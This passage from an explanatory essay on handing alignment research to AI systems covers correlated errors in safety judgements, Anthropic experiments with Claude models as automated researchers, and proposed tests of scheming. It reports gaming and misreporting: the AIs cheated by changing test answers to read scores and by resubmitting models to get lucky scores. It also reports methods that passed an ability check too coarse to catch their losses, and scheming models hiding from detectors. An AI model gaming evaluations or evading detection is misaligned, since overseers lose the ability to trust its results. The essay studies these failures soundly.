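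Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose ten papers all find that a new AI is not scheming. Each would find this 90% of the time for an honest AI and 30% of the time for a schemer. Before reading the papers, the developers think the two are equally likely. If the papers' errors are independent, the chance that the AI is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on a false theory of how AI models behave, in which case they would find a schemer honest as often as they would an honest AI. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 11, and more papers based on the same theory would not reduce it further.

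Other sciences survive such mistakes because later work corrects them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity eventually led physicists to abandon the idea, and the delay did no great harm. But an overconfident judgement about a powerful AI could lead developers to deploy it before anybody found the error.

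Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing remedies are enough. Developers could train an AI to predict the results of honesty tests, hoping that it learns to design better ones, but its predictions will not measure honesty if the existing tests do not. Breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones can help, but somebody still has to combine the answers and allow for the errors they share. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) likewise finds it unclear how to supervise fuzzy work beyond the level of human experts.

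The paper's weakness is that it does not measure how often such errors occur. Human researchers also share assumptions and overlook one another's mistakes. The reasons for expecting AI research to be worse are plausible, but the paper does not directly compare AI research with human research.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic has tested AIs as researchers on problems with clear scores. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The stronger model scores 0 if it only matches the weak model and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the stronger model would be right 80% of the time with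 correct labels, then being right 75% of the time earns the stronger model a score of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The AIs reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the AIs' best method, which they had developed on conversations, also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their next best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the AIs' methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, they found no significant improvement.

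The AIs also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For instance, they changed their answer to one test question, resubmitted everything and learned the right answer from the change in score. Anthropic caught the cheating and disqualified those entries. People could still understand the AIs' ideas, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked automated researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small models, including flattery and deception. The best methods reduced all ten, even on tests the AIs had never seen. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced human researchers also submitted ideas, and the AIs overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas,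 and each AI result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

They detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the AI had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. According to an appendix to the company's online version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the winning methods also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check for lost abilities passed them anyway, because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

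An experiment came close to one of Clymer's small steps. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65% is not an independent result. In the main experiment, Claude models did the research, watched for cheating, and carried out and judged the audits, so a blind spot they shared could have gone unnoticed.

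These experiments support Carlsmith's view that AI can already do useful alignment research where success is easy to measure. They also fit the automation collapse argument, because people chose the tests and had to work out afterwards how the AIs had cheated. The experiments provide little evidence about fuzzy tasks, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

### What evidence would change minds

The two sides disagree about several things that researchers could at least partly test.

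| Question | Evidence for handing over | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Does good work carry over from tasks that people can check? | Models trained under weak checkers do nearly as well on hard tasks as models trained under strong ones | Their work gets much worse as the checkers get weaker |
| Can people recognise good reasoning about a question they have got wrong? | An AI trained by mistaken judges reaches the right answer | It learns to repeat their mistake |
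| Do successive AIs correct the errors they inherit? | Flaws planted in the first system shrink over several generations | The flaws persist or grow |
| Can reviewers find the errors in a large body of AI research? | They find nearly all the errors that a test team has hidden | They miss many, especially errors that several papers share |

Researchers could turn Yudkowsky's imaginary foundation into a real experiment by training a model only on texts written before 1887 and having people judge it while playing physicists who believe in the aether. They could then show the model Michelson and Morley's results and see whether it gave up the aether or defended it to please the judges. It would be encouraging if the model gave up the aether, though Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a more capable AI might behave differently on a question nobody has settled.

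Scheming is harder to test for, because a scheming model may recognise that it is being tested. Clymer suggests training against one detection method and then checking with another. If the second method still found scheming after the first had stopped finding it, developers would know that training had hidden the problem. If neither found any, Habryka's worry would remain, because both methods might miss the same scheming.

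The sides also disagree about how much time there will be, which laboratory experiments cannot settle. If governments agreed on and enforced a long pause, people could spend years checking research that they would otherwise have to accept within weeks, and Clymer's comparison would favour keeping humans in charge for longer. If rival developers press ahead, a company that insists on understanding every result may fall behind one that does not.
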